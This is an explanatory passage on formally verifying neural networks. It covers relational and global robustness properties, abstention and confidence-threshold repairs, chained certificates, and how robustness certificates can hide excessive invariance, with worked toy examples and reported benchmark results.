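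A relational verifier instead bounds the difference between matching neurons. Here x1 + x2 differs between the two copies by at most 0.02, and so does x1 − x2. Both ReLUs are on, so h1 and h2 also differ by at most 0.02 each, and the scores by at most 0.04. As before, this bound is twice the true limit of 0.02 because intervals don't record that x2 cancels.

When a ReLU might be on in one copy and off in the other, the difference between its outputs lies somewhere between zero and the difference between its inputs. If that input difference d can be anything from −0.02 to 0.02, the tightest pair of straight lines around the possible output differences is

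0.5d − 0.01 and 0.5d + 0.01.

These lines allow an output difference of 0.01 even when d is zero and the two outputs must be equal. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, remove this error by splitting on the sign of d. When d is positive, the output difference lies between 0 and d, and both limits are already straight lines. Their tool, SABRE, estimates which neuron's split would tighten the final bound most, makes that split, and repeats. It can't settle every problem, however long it runs, because knowing the sign of d doesn't determine whether either copy of the neuron is on.

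### Stability for every pair of inputs

Global robustness extends the requirement from the neighbors of one input to all close pairs in a whole set of inputs. For labels, it says

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′), for all x and x′.

No classifier that uses two labels can satisfy this on a connected set, such as all images whose pixel values can vary continuously between black and white. Any two images in such a set can be linked by a chain of images, each less than ε from the next. If every close pair had the same label, the whole chain would too, so no two images in the set could have different labels. The small network gives different labels to (0.351, 0.2) and (0.349, 0.2), which are 0.002 apart, and for every ε there is a pair closer than ε with different labels.

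The argument also applies to text. Changing, adding or deleting one word at a time can turn any text into any other. A classifier that never changes its label after a one-word edit therefore gives every text the same label. Certificates for single inputs avoid this problem because certification can fail for inputs near the decision boundary.

Cullen and colleagues describe one repair, a version of global robustness that lets two close inputs have different outputs if the network abstains on at least one of them. In the small network, changing each input by up to 0.01 from any starting point changes the score by at most 0.02. Suppose the network outputs A only if the score is above 0.01, outputs B only if it is below −0.01, and otherwise abstains. Moving between A and B then requires the score to change by more than 0.02, so changing each input by up to 0.01 can't switch the output from one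 to the other.

Athavale and colleagues use a confidence threshold κ. If the network's confidence in its label for x is above κ, every x′ close to x must have the same label, even if the network's confidence at x′ is low. If we measure the small network's confidence by the size of its score, the threshold for a distance of 0.01 is 0.02. This is twice the limit for abstention because only one of the two inputs needs a confidence above the threshold. Athavale and colleagues extended an existing verifier to handle softmax, which produces the confidence values, and search for the lowest κ at which the property holds.

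With this kind of proof, a verifier has to establish the confidence threshold κ only once. The deployed system can then check each new input by running the network and comparing its confidence with κ, which takes almost no extra computation. But a network that always abstains or is never confident also satisfies the guarantee, so a claim of global robustness means little unless it comes with the share of real inputs that clear the threshold.

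The third repair drops labels and limits how much a numeric output can change:

if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, then |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ, for all x and x′ in Ω,

where N is one of the network's outputs and Ω is a box of allowed inputs. A numeric output can change gradually along the walk, so there is no contradiction.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems of this kind, with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons and time limits of seven minutes to two hours. An earlier relational verifier, RaVeN, settled 115 of them without splitting. SABRE settled another 204, for a total of 319, or 39%. Two versions that split individual neurons, as ordinary branch and bound does, settled only 93 and 98 of the problems that RaVeN had left open. But they did better than SABRE on CIFAR-10, especially when the two inputs had to be very close together.

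"Global" means something different for each kind of network in this test. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Ω is the full range of flight situations in the original benchmark. For the image classifiers, Ω is a small box around one image, in which each pixel can change by between 2/256 and 12/256, and the two inputs can differ by between 1/256 and 3/256. Because those proofs only compare near-copies of one image, they don't show that the network treats two separate photographs of a stop sign alike.

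Relational methods can also compare two networks, such as a model before and after quantization. The verification competition's new specification format allows properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tool proved 46 of the 50 properties in the isomorphic_acasxu benchmark and refuted the other four. Judging by its name, this benchmark compares equivalent versions of the collision-avoidance networks. The tools refuted all 50 properties in monotonic_acasxu, which presumably requires an output to move in only one direction as an input grows.

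### Linking certificates together

Two inputs may be too far apart for one certificate to cover both. If the certified balls around them overlap, their labels must still match, because any input in the overlap has the same label as both centers. The same argument extends to a chain of overlapping balls of any length. Li, Rimanic and colleagues' certificates for rotation rely on such a chain, with balls along the curve of rotated images.

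The chain between two unrelated photographs would be long. If the color values of two 224-by-224 images typically differ by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the images are about 116 apart in the L2 norm. Certified balls of radius 0.5 overlap only if their centers are less than 1 apart, so the chain needs more than 100 balls. Most of the centers would be blends of the two photographs. Each blend would need its own certificate, and the chain breaks if the network's confidence on any of them is too low to certify.

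Similarity doesn't chain in this way. Each link allows some movement, and the movements can all go in the same direction. If a score can change by δ per link, it can change by kδ over k links. Angles add up in the same manner. A cosine of 0.5 allows a turn of 60 degrees, so three links can reverse a vector completely:

(1, 0) → (0.5, 0.87) → (−0.5, 0.87) → (−1, 0).

Each vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the one before it, but the last vector points in the opposite direction to the first. To keep the cosine between the first and last vectors above 0.5 over ten links, each link would have to guarantee a turn of less than 6 degrees, or a cosine above about 0.995.

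The guarantee ends sooner with Xia and colleagues' certificates for image encoders. Each certificate limits the angle between the original feature at the center of a ball and the smoothed feature elsewhere in the ball. If two balls overlap, the original features at their centers can therefore each be 60 degrees from the smoothed feature at a shared point, and 120 degrees from each other. In a chain of three overlapping balls, the original features at the first and last centers can point in opposite directions.

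Each certificate in a chain has some chance of being wrong when it comes from randomized smoothing. If that chance is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 100 certificates is wrong can be as high as 10%. Taking more noisy copies per certificate reduces this risk with fairly little extra computation, so most of the computation comes from needing 100 certificates.

### When the decision ought to change

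A series of small changes, each too slight to matter, can turn an input into one that deserves a different label, even though the model gives every input in the series the same label. This can happen even within a single certified ball.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a classifier of handwritten digits that other researchers had trained and certified. The certificates showed that it labeled at least 87% of test images correctly, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within this limit that would make people read a different digit. Their program found the training image of another digit that best matched a test image, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then made the test image more like it. One of the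 researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labeled the altered images.

For 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-made ones, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. The classifier mostly kept the old label, as the certificates had correctly guaranteed, even when that label was no longer right. It agreed with people on only about 60% of the program's images (the paper gives both 60% and 63%) and 12% of the hand-made ones.

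This failure is called excessive invariance, and training for robustness can make it worse. At a smaller limit of 0.3, the program changed the digit that people saw in 21 images. An ordinary network gave the new label for 33% of these images, while a network adversarially trained for this limit gave it for none. Rotating and shifting the training images helped somewhat, but networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

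A classifier can be certified at such a large radius because the test images are almost purely black and white. Images of two different digits usually differ by nearly the full brightness range at some pixel, so balls of radius 0.4 around them don't overlap, and the network can give each ball its own label. People can still read the grayish images in between, but the test set doesn't include them, so test accuracy doesn't reveal the network's mistakes on them.

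Most certificates for photographs use a much smaller radius. Changing every pixel by 1/255 would not make anyone mistake a cat for a dog. But a larger radius can also cover changes to what the photograph shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and the change had an L2 norm of 19. Rotating the earlier black-and-white image by one degree produces a change with a norm of about 20. A ball large enough to cover that harmless rotation would also cover changes as large as the one that removed the bird.

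A better measure of distance would have to place each image closer to every image that deserves the same label than to any image that deserves a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. A developer who had the measure and one correctly labeled example of each class could classify any new image perfectly without the network, by finding the closest example.

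Certifying the representation as well as the label doesn't solve this problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines excessive invariance for any layer of a network and describes a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its brightness is above 0.5. This makes the classifier very stable, because most small changes don't push a pixel across the threshold. But an image that people read as a one and an image that they read as a four can become identical after this step. The network then computes the same representations for both, by the same mechanism, and gives them the same label.

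A certificate can also apply to an answer that was wrong from the start. Cullen and colleagues describe a randomized classifier that ignores its input and outputs the same class 75% of the time. The smoothing formula gives it a certified radius of about 0.67σ for every input, yet with ten equally common classes it would be right only 10% of the time. They suggest that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii, because they usually lie close to a decision boundary, but no theorem guarantees this. They think a certificate scheme currently gives reliable information about a particular input only when that input fails to get a certificate.

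That conclusion seems too pessimistic for a developer who has labeled test data. The classifier that ignores its input would have a certified accuracy of only 10%, so nobody would deploy it. If the classifier labels the original input correctly and an attacker can change that input only within the certified radius, the certificate rules out a successful attack. But the developer doesn't know the correct label for a new input, so Cullen and colleagues' objection still applies there.

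The usual reply to both criticisms is that a certificate's value depends on its specification. The digit classifier met its specification, which mistakenly required the same label for images that people read differently. A developer can choose a smaller radius or require that some changes alter the decision. In the small network, for example, a verifier can prove that the decision is B whenever x1 is between 0.2 and 0.3 and x2 is between 0.1 and 0.2, because the score there is never above −0.1. Together with the certificate around the reference input, this proves that the network responds to a drop in x1 as well as ignoring changes in x2. For a real task, someone still has to list the changes that should alter the decision.
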